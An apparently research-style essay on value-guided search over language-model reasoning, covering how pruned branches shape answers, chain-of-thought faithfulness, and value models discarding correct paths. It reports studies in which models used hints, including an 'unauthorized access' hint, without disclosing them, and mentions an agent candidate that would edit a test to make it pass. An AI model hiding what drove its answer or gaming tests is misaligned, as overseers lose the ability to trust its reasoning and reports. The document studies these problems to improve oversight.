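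The 6 bits are also an upper limit on how much selection can favor any one trace. A text can come out of a four-way choice only if the policy wrote it at least once in four draws, so selection can make it at most four times as likely. Over three steps the limit is 4³ = 64, and $\log_2 64 = 6$. If the policy alone would write a particular three-step trace 1% of the time, selection can raise that to 64% at most. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists bounds for a family of related divergences, and the strictest of these approach the same limit, which is $\ln n$ for a single choice among $n$ candidates.

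The limits grow quickly in a long task. One agent in the study by Bhandari and colleagues considered eight candidates per turn and took 34 turns on average, so it proposed about 271 actions and ran 34. Naming the chosen actions would take up to 102 bits, and the shift could be as large as 59 bits. The bound applies even though the selector reads the whole list at once, because it still returns one of eight independent draws. With a shift that large, the agent could routinely produce runs that the policy alone would almost never produce.

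Neither measure reflects how much a choice matters. Choosing between two synonyms and choosing between changing a user's code and asking first can each take one bit.

### Branches that count only through their rank

A pruned branch affected the answer if removing it, and changing nothing else, would have led the system to return a different one. Testing a passage in a single written chain of thought this way takes an experiment, because the model read the passage before writing the rest. In a search over separate candidates, the result can usually be worked out from the selection rule with simple arithmetic.

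Some searches draw one candidate at a time and accept the first that reaches a fixed score, a method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. Each draft passes or fails on its own score, so the same draft would survive without the failed ones, which only add time. Yet this rule shifts the output more than best-of-n does for the same average number of drafts. If one draft in four reaches the required score, the system writes four drafts on average and the shift is 2 bits, compared with at most 0.92 bits for the best of four. A large shift is therefore not evidence that any particular pruned branch influenced the output.

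In best-of-n and beam search, a pruned branch affects the answer only through its rank. Removing any one of the nine pruned candidates in the example would leave the same three surviving steps. "Ask the user" could have scored 0.69 or 0.01 without changing the result. At 0.72 it would have replaced "fix the parser", and the policy would never have written the steps that came after that fix.

These systems do not pass the text of a pruned candidate to later steps. Kang and colleagues discard the unchosen actions and draw the next set from a history that contains only the chosen ones. One of the comparison methods in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) samples three pairs of reasoning and action at each step and adds only the selected pair to the agent's history. One step before it wrote "read dates as day-first", the policy had proposed asking the user, but it no longer had access to that proposal.

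A pruned branch can also affect the answer by displacing another branch. In the earlier beam search example, A took C's place in the first round and was pruned in the second. Without A, the search would have kept and extended C, which might have led to a different answer. A may therefore have changed the outcome even though it does not appear in the surviving trace.

A candidate's rank can depend on the losing candidates when the selector compares candidates with one another. In one of the methods that Kang and colleagues tested, a language model compares the candidates two at a time and the system combines the margins. Suppose the model rates "fix the parser" 1 point better than "ask the user" and 1 point better than "rewrite the module", but rates "ask the user" 5 points better than "rewrite the module". If the system adds up the margins, "ask the user" comes first with −1 + 5 = 4, ahead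 of "fix the parser" with 1 + 1 = 2. If "rewrite the module", the lowest-scoring candidate, is removed, "fix the parser" comes first. A value model that scores each candidate separately cannot produce this effect.

A software agent's actions can change files and start programs. If a search ran an action, rejected it and returned to an earlier step without a full reset, every later step would run in an environment that the pruned branch had altered. Zainullina and colleagues could not reliably save and restore the state of their Docker containers, the isolated environments they worked in, so their agent ran only the selected action.

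### Averages

Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores found below a step, so a weak branch can lower that step's value. Suppose a search on the failing test tries two continuations of "fix the parser". Reading dates as day-first scores 0.9 on each of three visits, and guessing the order from other dates then scores 0.3 on each of three more. The value of "fix the parser" is 0.9 after the first three visits, then falls to 0.75, 0.66 and 0.60. It is now lower than the value of the rival step "ask the user", which is 0.7.

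The weak continuation has changed the comparison, even though the search would not have selected it. If the search abandons "fix the parser" as a result, it also loses the best continuation in the tree. In searches that commit to the most-visited step, the influence is indirect, because a lower average steers later visits to other steps. The influence also fades if the search keeps returning to the strong continuation. With three visits to the weak one, the average for "fix the parser" reaches 0.7 after six visits to the strong one and exceeds it after seven. A pruned branch is therefore most likely to change the result when the search budget is small.

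Averaging is one of several rules for passing values up the tree. *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search* (2020) recounts an early analysis by Coulom, who argued that averaging underestimates a step's value and that taking the best child's value overestimates it. Coulom proposed mixing the two, giving the best child's value more weight as the search visits that child more often. *MC-NEST* (2024), a mathematics method, replaces the parent's value with the mean of its old value and its best child's. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, the typical rule is an average or sum for mathematics, the maximum for code that tests can check, and the minimum for questions that depend on retrieved documents, where one weak step can spoil the answer.

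With children at 0.9 and 0.3, equal visits and a rival at 0.7, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Parent's value | Against the rival | Influence of the 0.3 child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | Loses | Pulls the value down |
| Maximum | 0.90 | Wins | None |
| Mean of old value (here 0.60) and best child | 0.75 | Wins | None in this update |
| Minimum | 0.30 | Loses | Sets the value |

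The same weak branch can be decisive or irrelevant, depending on a line of code that the user never sees.

### Votes and merged drafts

In a weighted vote, the same removal test shows which unseen paths mattered. Suppose the question is which date order the programmer intended, and the search finishes three paths. One scores 0.5 and ends in month-first. The other two score 0.4 and 0.3 and end in day-first, so day-first wins by 0.7 to 0.5. Without the path that scored 0.3, month-first would have won by 0.5 to 0.4. Removing the month-first path would not have changed the result.

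Wang and colleagues found that ending their search with a weighted vote gave much better results than returning the highest-scoring path, so the votes of the unseen paths improve the results. With up to 128 paths voting, removing one will rarely change the answer, but removing a group of paths that agree could. Candidates pruned before reaching an answer have no vote, so they affect the answer only through the rank effects described above.

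When a system merges or revises drafts, the text of a discarded draft can influence the next one. In Sequential Refine, one of the methods that Kang and colleagues combined with their own, the model summarises a finished run, then starts again with that summary in its context. One such round, combined with selection among actions, did better than choosing the best of seven complete runs, at less than half the estimated cost. The comparison does not isolate the summary's contribution, because selection among actions also helped. Wei and colleagues describe tree searches that work on the same principle, where each node is a complete solution and each new branch rewrites an earlier one.

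Suppose the failing-test system merged its drafts. Given the discarded candidate "ask the user which behaviour is intended", the policy might fix the parser and add a note that it had assumed day-first dates. The discarded candidate would have supplied part of the answer. A reader would see the note but would not know that it came from a proposal to stop and ask.

The limits calculated earlier also don't apply to merging, because they hold only when the system returns one of several independent draws from the policy. A policy that is given other drafts can write something it would almost never have produced from the question alone, so the number of candidates doesn't limit how far the output can shift.

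### When is it hidden deliberation?

The phrase "hidden deliberation" implies that considerations the reader cannot see helped determine the answer. It suits merging best, because later reasoning uses the content of earlier drafts. It also reasonably describes tree search with averaged values, where a poor result under one step can turn the search toward another. It fits a selector that compares candidates side by side if the comparison with a losing candidate affected which one won. It fits a weighted vote less well, because the unseen paths can determine the answer but none influences another.

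A candidate that failed a fixed threshold had no effect on the answer. In the example, "edit the test", which scored 0.12, also had no effect on the answer, but it may still matter to someone who wants to know what the policy can propose.

"Ask the user" is harder to classify. The patch would have been the same without it, but the system did compare asking with not asking, and asking scored lower by no more than 0.02. The surviving trace gives no sign that the choice was close. "Hidden comparison" seems a more accurate name than "hidden deliberation", because the value model only scored the two options, and no later reasoning used the rejected one.

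Google's Deep Think may be closest to merging, but outsiders often cannot tell which description fits a commercial system.

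## Can every step be faithful while the trace misrepresents the choice?

In the failing-test example, the system took all three steps in the surviving trace, and together they produced the patch. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" both for whether the steps shown produced the answer and for whether the trace reflects why the system chose that path over others. A trace can be faithful to the steps without being faithful to the choice if it omits why the system rejected the other paths.

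### What the usual definition covers

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the process behind it and so cannot match it exactly.

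This definition covers the choice only if "the model" means the whole system rather than the policy alone. The policy only writes the steps, but the whole system's reasoning process also includes the comparison that removed the other candidates, so a trace that omits the comparison is less faithful. This wider reading seems right for a value-guided search, since the user's answer comes from the whole system. The common tests fit the narrower reading. They corrupt or delete part of a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, so they cannot reveal anything about a path that the system never showed.

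Jacovi and Goldberg address the choice more directly in another 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They draw on research which finds that people's explanations usually answer "why this rather than that?" In their example, "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank something, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

The same paper describes how a hidden choice can undermine a faithful explanation. In some text classifiers, a selector picks out a few words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative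 reviews, but its training rewards picking words that people would give as reasons, so it passes on "disappointed" and the predictor returns "negative". Although the predictor relied on "disappointed", the selector had already determined the result based on "Iran".

That example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for signs of the problem in real systems. They trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words, not the words. For one system and a set of film reviews, the classifier predicted the system's decision 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This shows that the selection alone carried information about the decision, though it doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions. In a value-guided search, the value model is the selector, and it picks among whole passages of reasoning.

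### A system built for faithful steps

Creswell and Shanahan (2022) combined separate reasoning steps with a learned value function in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*. They call a system faithful if its computations mirror the rules of logical validity. Each step consists of some selected statements and one inference from them. A trace is *connected* if every selected statement comes from the supplied context or from an earlier inference. It is *valid* if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its selected statements.

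Separate language models, each with 7 billion parameters, do the different parts of the work:

| Component | What it reads | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Question, context and earlier inferences | Labels of the statements to combine |
| Inference | Only the selected statements | One new statement |
| Halter, first stage | Question and latest inference | Whether the system can answer yet |
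| Halter, second stage | Latest inference and answer choices | The answer |
| Value function | Question, context and trace so far | Probability that the latest step is "correct" |

One of their examples is the question of which of four measures would most effectively reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. From these, the inference model derives the statement that an airport runway is a kind of pathway. Combining this with the statement that congestion usually falls as the number of pathways rises gives the next conclusion, that more runways mean less congestion. The halter then matches that sentence to the choice "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

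The inference model isn't given the question, so it cannot work backwards from a likely answer. The halter's second stage isn't given the question either, except in true-or-false problems, where the question contains the statement to judge. Without the question, it has to rely on the last inference. To test whether the answers depended on the reasoning, Creswell and Shanahan gave the system the context from a different problem. Its accuracy on science questions fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. The accuracy of a comparison model that wrote a proof and an answer together fell only from 64.6% to 30.0%, so it could often answer without the right context. This is good evidence that the system's traces are faithful to the steps.

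However, they ran that test without the search. In the full system, the value function guides a beam search over possible next steps. It takes the question as input, so the question can affect the answer through the choice among traces. The selection model also takes the question as input, but the statements it selects appear in the trace, while the value function's scores do not.

If the search held four traces that ended in four different answers, the value function would determine which answer was returned, even though each answer followed from its own trace. Repeating the wrong-context test with the search on would help show how much this matters. If accuracy rose well above 9.4%, the extra correct answers would probably come from what the value function had learned about such questions.

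Suppose the airport context also stated that feedback helps pilots land on schedule and that landing on schedule reduces congestion. A second trace could then reach "providing performance feedback to pilots" by equally sound steps. The question is which measure is *most* effective, but neither trace compares the two. If the value function gave the runway trace 0.8 and the feedback trace 0.6, the system would choose runways only by comparing these scores, which the reader never sees.

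The way the value function is trained makes its scores harder to predict. Creswell and Shanahan count a step as "correct" only if it is logically valid and also lies on the shortest known proof. A valid step can therefore get a low score because it is a detour. Yet one of the system's ten highest-scoring traces derives the same statement, "the rabbit needs the rabbit", three times in a row. Creswell and Shanahan attribute this repetition to the training data, where proofs often repeat steps. A reader can check that each repetition is valid, but can't tell from the trace that repetition may have helped it get selected.

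The system has one protection against the hidden decisions that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. Creswell and Shanahan trained each component separately and never trained the whole system for final-answer accuracy, so training put less pressure on the value function to select an answer first and then favour traces that lead to it. The value model in Value-Guided Search lacks this protection because Wang and colleagues trained it to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

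Creswell and Shanahan guarantee that the conclusion follows from the context if every inference is correct. On Proof Writer, a set of artificial logic problems, the inference model was right at least 99.9% of the time when it received the right statements. On the science questions, 64% of its inferences passed an automatic comparison with the reference inferences. The guarantee does not cover whether other valid traces existed, where they led, or why the value function ranked them lower. The search raised accuracy on five-step logic problems from 38.4% to 63.4%, so it changed the outcome of at least a quarter of them.

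### Does a proof need its failed attempts?

Mathematicians leave failed attempts out of published proofs. This doesn't make the proofs less trustworthy, because readers can check every step. The same is true of AlphaProof's Lean proofs, however many branches the search tried, and of valid traces for Creswell and Shanahan's logic problems. If the context is consistent, two valid traces cannot prove opposite conclusions, so the value function can affect whether the system finds a proof but not which conclusion is provable.

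This is a good defence of pruning when the surviving trace is a proof. A choice between plans is different, because a plan can be wrong even if every step in it is sound. In the failing-test example, a programmer could check the new parser line by line, find no mistakes, and still not know whether the system should have asked the user first. To judge that, the programmer would need to know that asking was an option and what counted against it.

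Most written reasoning falls somewhere between a proof and a plan, because readers can check the steps but sometimes miss an error. The number of failed attempts then matters even for a question with one right answer. Suppose a careful reader catches the mistake in 95% of wrong solutions. A single wrong solution has a 5% chance of getting past the reader. If a search produces 20 independent wrong solutions, the chance that at least one of them would get past is

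$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

The more branches a search generates, the more likely it is that at least one will be wrong but convincing, and a value model that favours convincing text may well pick that one. Readers of a trace therefore need to know how many branches the search tried, for much the same reason that readers of a medical trial want to know how many outcomes the researchers measured. A perfect proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, however many attempts the search makes, so mathematicians can safely discard their failed attempts.

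### Pruning that cannot change the move

Chess programs have long skipped most of the moves they could examine, and one standard method, alpha-beta pruning, does so without affecting the result. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees it a score of at least 5, and then finds a reply to move B that would hold it to 3. B is therefore worth at most 3, so the program can skip the remaining replies to B, because A is better whatever they are worth.

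The program therefore picks a move as good as the one it would have picked after examining every position to the same depth, using the same scores for the final positions. With 36 possible moves in each position and a look-ahead of four moves, there are 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, final positions. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to score only 2 × 36² − 1 = 2,591 of them. A record of the search could omit the other 99.8% without omitting anything that might have changed the decision. The move may still be a bad one because the scores are usually estimates, but pruning doesn't cause that error.

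A learned value model provides no such proof. Its pruning would be equally safe only if a candidate's score were an upper bound on the scores of all its continuations. An outcome value model's score is an estimate, and some continuations will score higher. In the earlier beam search example, B scored 0.64 and one of its continuations scored 0.81. The search had pruned C at 0.62, but that score did not rule out a continuation at 0.95.

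Some systems can prove that certain branches are useless. When Lean rejects an invalid step, for example, no proof could have included it. But a reader of the surviving trace cannot tell whether the system ruled out a missing branch or merely ranked it lower.

### Unfaithfulness within a single chain

All of this assumes that the surviving steps are faithful, which is often untrue even without a search. In April 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others were more troubling, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When the model used a hint, the researchers checked whether it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought.

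Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases.

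These were artificial quizzes on two models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model, so Anthropic's figures are not typical of reasoning models. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which matters for users who see only the answer. The rates also depend on how acknowledgments are classified. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

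None of these experiments used a value model to choose among chains, but some arithmetic shows how pruning could add to the problem. Suppose a policy mentions a hint in 25% of its chains, independently each time, and a search keeps one of four. If mentioning the hint doesn't affect a chain's score, the kept chain mentions it 25% of the time. If the value model always scores chains without the mention higher, perhaps because they look more like proper reasoning, the kept chain mentions the hint only when all four do, which happens 0.4% of the time. If it always scores chains with the mention higher, the rate rises to 68%. Selection can therefore make the kept chain more or less likely to disclose the hint than the policy's chains usually are. Even when the kept chain mentions the hint, the reader would not learn about the three discarded chains.

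### Are the worries overstated?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues set a strict standard, requiring the stated reasons to be sound, to affect the conclusion, and to include all the relevant causes. They argue that current chains of thought often fail this standard and that nobody should treat them as explanations without further checks. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models. They also note that a chain of thought does not explain why a model chooses a particular reasoning path. This applies even more when a separate model makes the choice. Creswell and Shanahan's traces do well on the first two requirements but fall short on the third if the value function's scores count as a relevant cause, as they probably should.

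Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete chains as unfaithful. A short text cannot include everything that influenced a large network, and leaving something out is different from misdescribing it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, they found that drawing 16 samples raised the chance that at least one chain mentioned it to nearly 90% for one small model. When the hint was in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference for the small models.

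They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written chain. To do this, they took the chain that the model had written with the hint, removed the hint from the question, and recorded how far the chain alone raised the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ is the question without the hint, $c$ is the model's original chain and $c_h$ is the chain it wrote after seeing the hint. If the probability is 0.10 with the original chain and 0.40 with the new one, the indirect effect is 0.30. In tests of three small models with the professor hint, the effect was clearly above zero on every task, even for chains that never mentioned the professor. The text of such a chain helps to produce the answer, so the chain is more than a cover story. Zaman and Srivastava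 acknowledge that the language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was not very accurate, but the results of their other faithfulness tests held when they kept only chains without the hint's words.

Their argument is persuasive for single chains, and on their terms a surviving trace is incomplete rather than false. But their test also shows that knowing the steps are faithful tells us little about the choice. In best-of-n, the value model affects the answer only by determining which text survives, so all of its influence passes through the trace. The trace would therefore score perfectly on their test even if it never mentioned the comparison.

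A 2024 forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, defends reading chains of thought by arguing that when a model needs several steps of computation in sequence, whatever it carries from one step to the next has to pass through the text it writes. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports this with an experiment. METR gave models mathematics problems too hard for them, along with clues too complicated to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 attempts, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked the clue out. A separate detector caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model used a clue, whether easy or hard, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions.

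METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. Still, the results are strong evidence that difficult reasoning tends to leave a readable record when one model does all of it in text. In a value-guided search, part of the decision is made by a value model that outputs only a number, so even a difficult comparison between two plans may leave no explanation in words.

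## How often does a value model discard a correct path?

Value-guided search routinely discards correct paths, usually without harm. If a search keeps 8 of 64 candidates and 58 of the 64 could lead to the right answer, it has to drop at least 50 good ones. Pruning does harm when it drops all of the good candidates, because the policy then has no correct path left to extend.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often a search fails because the value model discards a correct path. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as policies, with problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. To test unfamiliar problems, they left either Level 4 or Level 5 of MATH out of training and tested the models on that level. An outcome value model guided a beam search that kept 8 of 64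 candidates at each step. To check whether a candidate could still succeed, they ran rollouts from it (4 for GSM8K, 16 for MATH) and called it valid if at least one reached the right answer.

Some searches ended without a correct path. In 77.1% to 88.6% of these, depending on the model and the problems, the policy had written valid candidates at some step and the search had discarded all of them. In the rest, the policy had failed to write any valid candidates at some step.

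These percentages are shares of failures, not of all problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports that a Mistral 7B search with the same settings found a correct path for 84.0% of GSM8K problems. If selection caused 83.5% of the failures on the other 16%, as it did for Mistral in the first experiment, the value model would have discarded every valid path on about 13% of all problems.

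These estimates are rough because candidates were labelled by sampling rollouts from each. If all 64 candidates were equally poor, each with a 5% chance of success per rollout, then with 4 rollouts per candidate there would be a 19% chance that the eight survivors all look invalid while some of the other 56 look valid. The analysis would count this as a selection failure, even though no candidate was better than any other. With 16 rollouts, as used for MATH, the chance is only 0.1%, so the MATH figures (77.1% to 84.3%) are more reliable than the GSM8K ones. A "valid" path may also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

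### Search against repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues also compared the search with repeated sampling, in which the policy writes complete solutions independently and nothing is pruned. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished path is correct. The table shows how many percentage points the search's coverage was above or below that of repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. The last column shows the results when the training data contained no Level 5 problems.

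| Value model | Finished paths | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The search wins when each method finishes one path, but it has the advantage of considering eight candidates per step, while repeated sampling writes only one. With 32 finished paths, the search considers 256 candidates per step but solves fewer problems than repeated sampling. This deficit tends to grow with difficulty, even though the search is meant to help with hard problems. Unfamiliarity clearly worsened results for the outcome value model, but only slightly for the process reward model.

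Coverage counts a problem as solved even if the system can't tell which of its paths is correct. It is the right measure when a tool like Lean can check every result. A user who gets one unchecked answer may still be better off with a search, and the Value-Guided Search system described earlier beat majority voting in most comparisons.

Yu and colleagues also tried drawing candidates at random, with weights of $e^{\text{score}/T}$, instead of keeping the top eight. At $T = 10$, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0, so the scores have little effect. Drawing this way raised the rate of keeping a valid candidate by 11.2 points on unfamiliar Level 5 problems and by 1.6 points on GSM8K. This suggests that the value model's ranking was of little use on unfamiliar problems, perhaps because the top-scoring candidates often resemble one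 another and so tend to be wrong together.

### Why a larger pool can make selection worse

When Yu and colleagues increased the number of first-step candidates, up to 256, the policy produced a valid candidate for more of the problems. But the value model's success in keeping a valid candidate rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

Luck is one possible cause. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, treat a score as the path's true quality plus a random error. Say that the one correct path deserves 0.7, every wrong path deserves 0.5, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score among four wrong paths averages about 0.60. Among 63 wrong paths it averages about 0.73, so the search will pick a wrong path more often than not. Their estimate of the largest useful pool is

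$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in true quality and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. Here it gives about 8 candidates. That is cautious, since the best wrong score doesn't reach 0.7 on average until the pool has about 28. The limit is very sensitive to the quality of the scorer, though: halving the errors raises it from 8 to about 3,000.

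This model keeps the number of correct paths at one as the number of wrong paths grows. In practice, a policy that writes more candidates for the same question usually writes more correct ones too, and random errors can raise their scores as well. If all the errors were random in this way, the top-scoring path would be more likely to be correct in a larger pool. Random errors alone therefore can't explain why accuracy would fall as the pool grows, but systematic errors can. If 1% of candidates contain a wrong step that the value model always ranks first, the chance that the pool contains at least one of them rises from 8% with 8 candidates to 92% with 256.

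The risk of losing every viable candidate also grows with the length of the path. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, point out that a beam search has to keep a viable candidate at every step, because it can't return to one it has discarded. A search with a 5% chance of losing its last viable candidate at each of ten steps will fail about 40% of the time. Keeping more candidates helps, because more wrong ones must then outscore every viable one for the search to fail.

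Pruning can discard a correct path even when the scores are perfect. An outcome value is an average over a branch's continuations, so a branch can score low even if its best continuation is correct, as in the failing-test example. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example where beam search rejects the better branches even though the value function has no estimation error.

### Wrong steps with high scores

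A value model can also give a high score to a wrong but plausible step. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call this error overcredit bias in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. They compared several models on PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps with known errors. PRISM is their retrained version of Qwen-PRM-7B.

| Model | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
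| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a common training set, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution incorrect. A model trained to score each step separately can do well on such data by accepting nearly every step. PRISM is instead trained on pairs of steps that follow the same text, to score the correct step higher than the wrong one. Some of the steps treated as wrong are taken from later in the same solution, so they may be true but come too early.

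They argue that accepting wrong steps is the worse error, and that rejecting correct ones mainly slows the search down. Their proof covers best-of-n, where the policy can always generate another correct solution, but not beam search, which cannot recover a branch it dropped at an early step. The two errors are also hard to separate in beam search, because it drops a valid path only when other candidates outscore it. Many of the selection failures that Yu and colleagues counted may therefore have involved wrong steps with inflated scores. PRISM improved guided beam search by up to 22% even though it rejected about three times as many correct steps as the original model, which suggests that inflated scores cause many of the failures.

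### Do stronger value models help?

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested Qwen-PRM-7B, a stronger scorer than those in the first experiment, on 23 sets of mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight complete solutions to each problem. At least one solution was correct for 79.8% of the problems, but the one with the highest final score was correct for only 72.7%. For about 7% of the problems, therefore, the value model scored an incorrect solution highest even though a correct one was available. Beam search did no better, at 71.9%, and generated considerably more text. The scores were less reliable early in a path, when pruning has the largest consequences. Their correlation with a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

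The same scorer did much worse outside mathematics. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, used it with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on five benchmarks. Beam search guided by its step scores raised accuracy on MATH, which is close to the scorer's training data, from 70.6% for a single attempt to 77.4%. On science questions, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 44.8%. Average accuracy across all five benchmarks fell from 47.9% to 46.0%.

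Pruning caused only some of the errors. When Fadeeva and colleagues took a majority vote among the search's five finished paths instead of returning the highest-scoring one, the average rose to 57.0%. So for many questions, correct paths had survived the pruning, but the value model scored them below an incorrect path at the end. Guiding the search by predicted outcomes instead of step correctness raised the average to 58.7% without a vote. Their own method combines both kinds of score, accepts candidates partly at random and ends with a vote. It reached 63.1%.

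Some results outside mathematics are more encouraging. Dalal and colleagues used a process reward model trained on mathematics to choose 4 of 16 candidates per step on questions from ten subjects, including medicine and logic. Accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points for three policies. When they instead ranked candidates by the probability the policy assigned to its own text, accuracy stayed flat for one policy and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the others. None of these tests of guided search on reasoning problems used a policy above 8 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues did not vary the size of their value models or the amount of training data, so the error rates in today's largest systems could be quite different.

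### Scores that include uncertainty

Park, Greenewald and colleagues found in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) that process reward models often overestimate a path's chance of success, especially for weak policies and unfamiliar problems. Correcting these overestimates doesn't necessarily save any valid paths, because beam search keeps the same candidates if the correction lowers every score but preserves their order.

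Knowing which scores to distrust may help more. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a search on a MATH problem in which a process reward model gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. The researchers then scored both steps repeatedly, switching off random parts of the scoring model each time. The wrong step's score had a standard deviation of about 0.18, twice its lead over the correct step, while the correct step's score varied by only about 0.03.

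The search uses this variation to decide which candidates to score further before keeping or dropping them. A scoring pass took 32 milliseconds and writing a step took 571, so the search could run about 18 passes in the time needed to write one extra step. With equal compute, it consistently beat best-of-n and ordinary beam search on MATH problems.

In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues built a value model that outputs a range of plausible values and chose candidates by sampling from those ranges. Coverage on GSM8K with 16 finished paths rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, close to the 90.8% of repeated sampling. However, coverage fell from 75.4% to 67.8% when the search could keep only one path. Joo and Klabjan keep the scores unchanged but select candidates that both score high and differ from one another, so that one shared error is less likely to affect them all. This improved guided search by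 17% to 35% on average.

### When pruning does little harm

*DecEx-RAG* (Leng, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared searches with and without pruning for a system that answers questions by looking up documents. At each step the system decides whether to stop, and whether to look something up or rely on what the model already knows. The pruned search followed only the better option, while the unpruned search followed both but still kept only the best wording of each sub-question or query.

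The best chains from the pruned and unpruned searches had the same number of steps for 85% of the questions and the same number of lookups for 87%. The chains may still differ, since two chains with the same number of lookups can search for different things. Better evidence is that the models Leng and colleagues trained on pruned searches gave exactly the right answer 36.6% of the time, compared with 36.3% for those trained on unpruned searches. Pruning also cut the time per question from 743 seconds to 135. The scores in this system came from actual rollouts, not from a trained value model, so the experiment shows that pruning can be nearly harmless when the scores are good.

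None of these studies measured how often the discarded branches contained a different goal or plan from the surviving one. Their labels only mark whether a step was correct or whether a path could reach the right answer. In the failing-test example, "fix the parser" and "ask the user" could both lead to a correct patch, so both would be labeled valid. "Edit the test so that it passes" would also be labeled valid if the label depended only on passing the test.

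## Can the reason for a rejection be recovered?

In the failing-test example, "ask the user" lost to "fix the parser" by 0.69 to 0.71, and the value model output nothing except those numbers. A typical value model converts the text into a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If $h$ is the hidden state at the last token, $w$ the learned weights and $b$ a constant, then

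$$r = w^{\top}h + b.$$

Some models also map $r$ to a value between 0 and 1. Very different texts can get the same score, so nobody can recover the reason for a rejection from the score alone.

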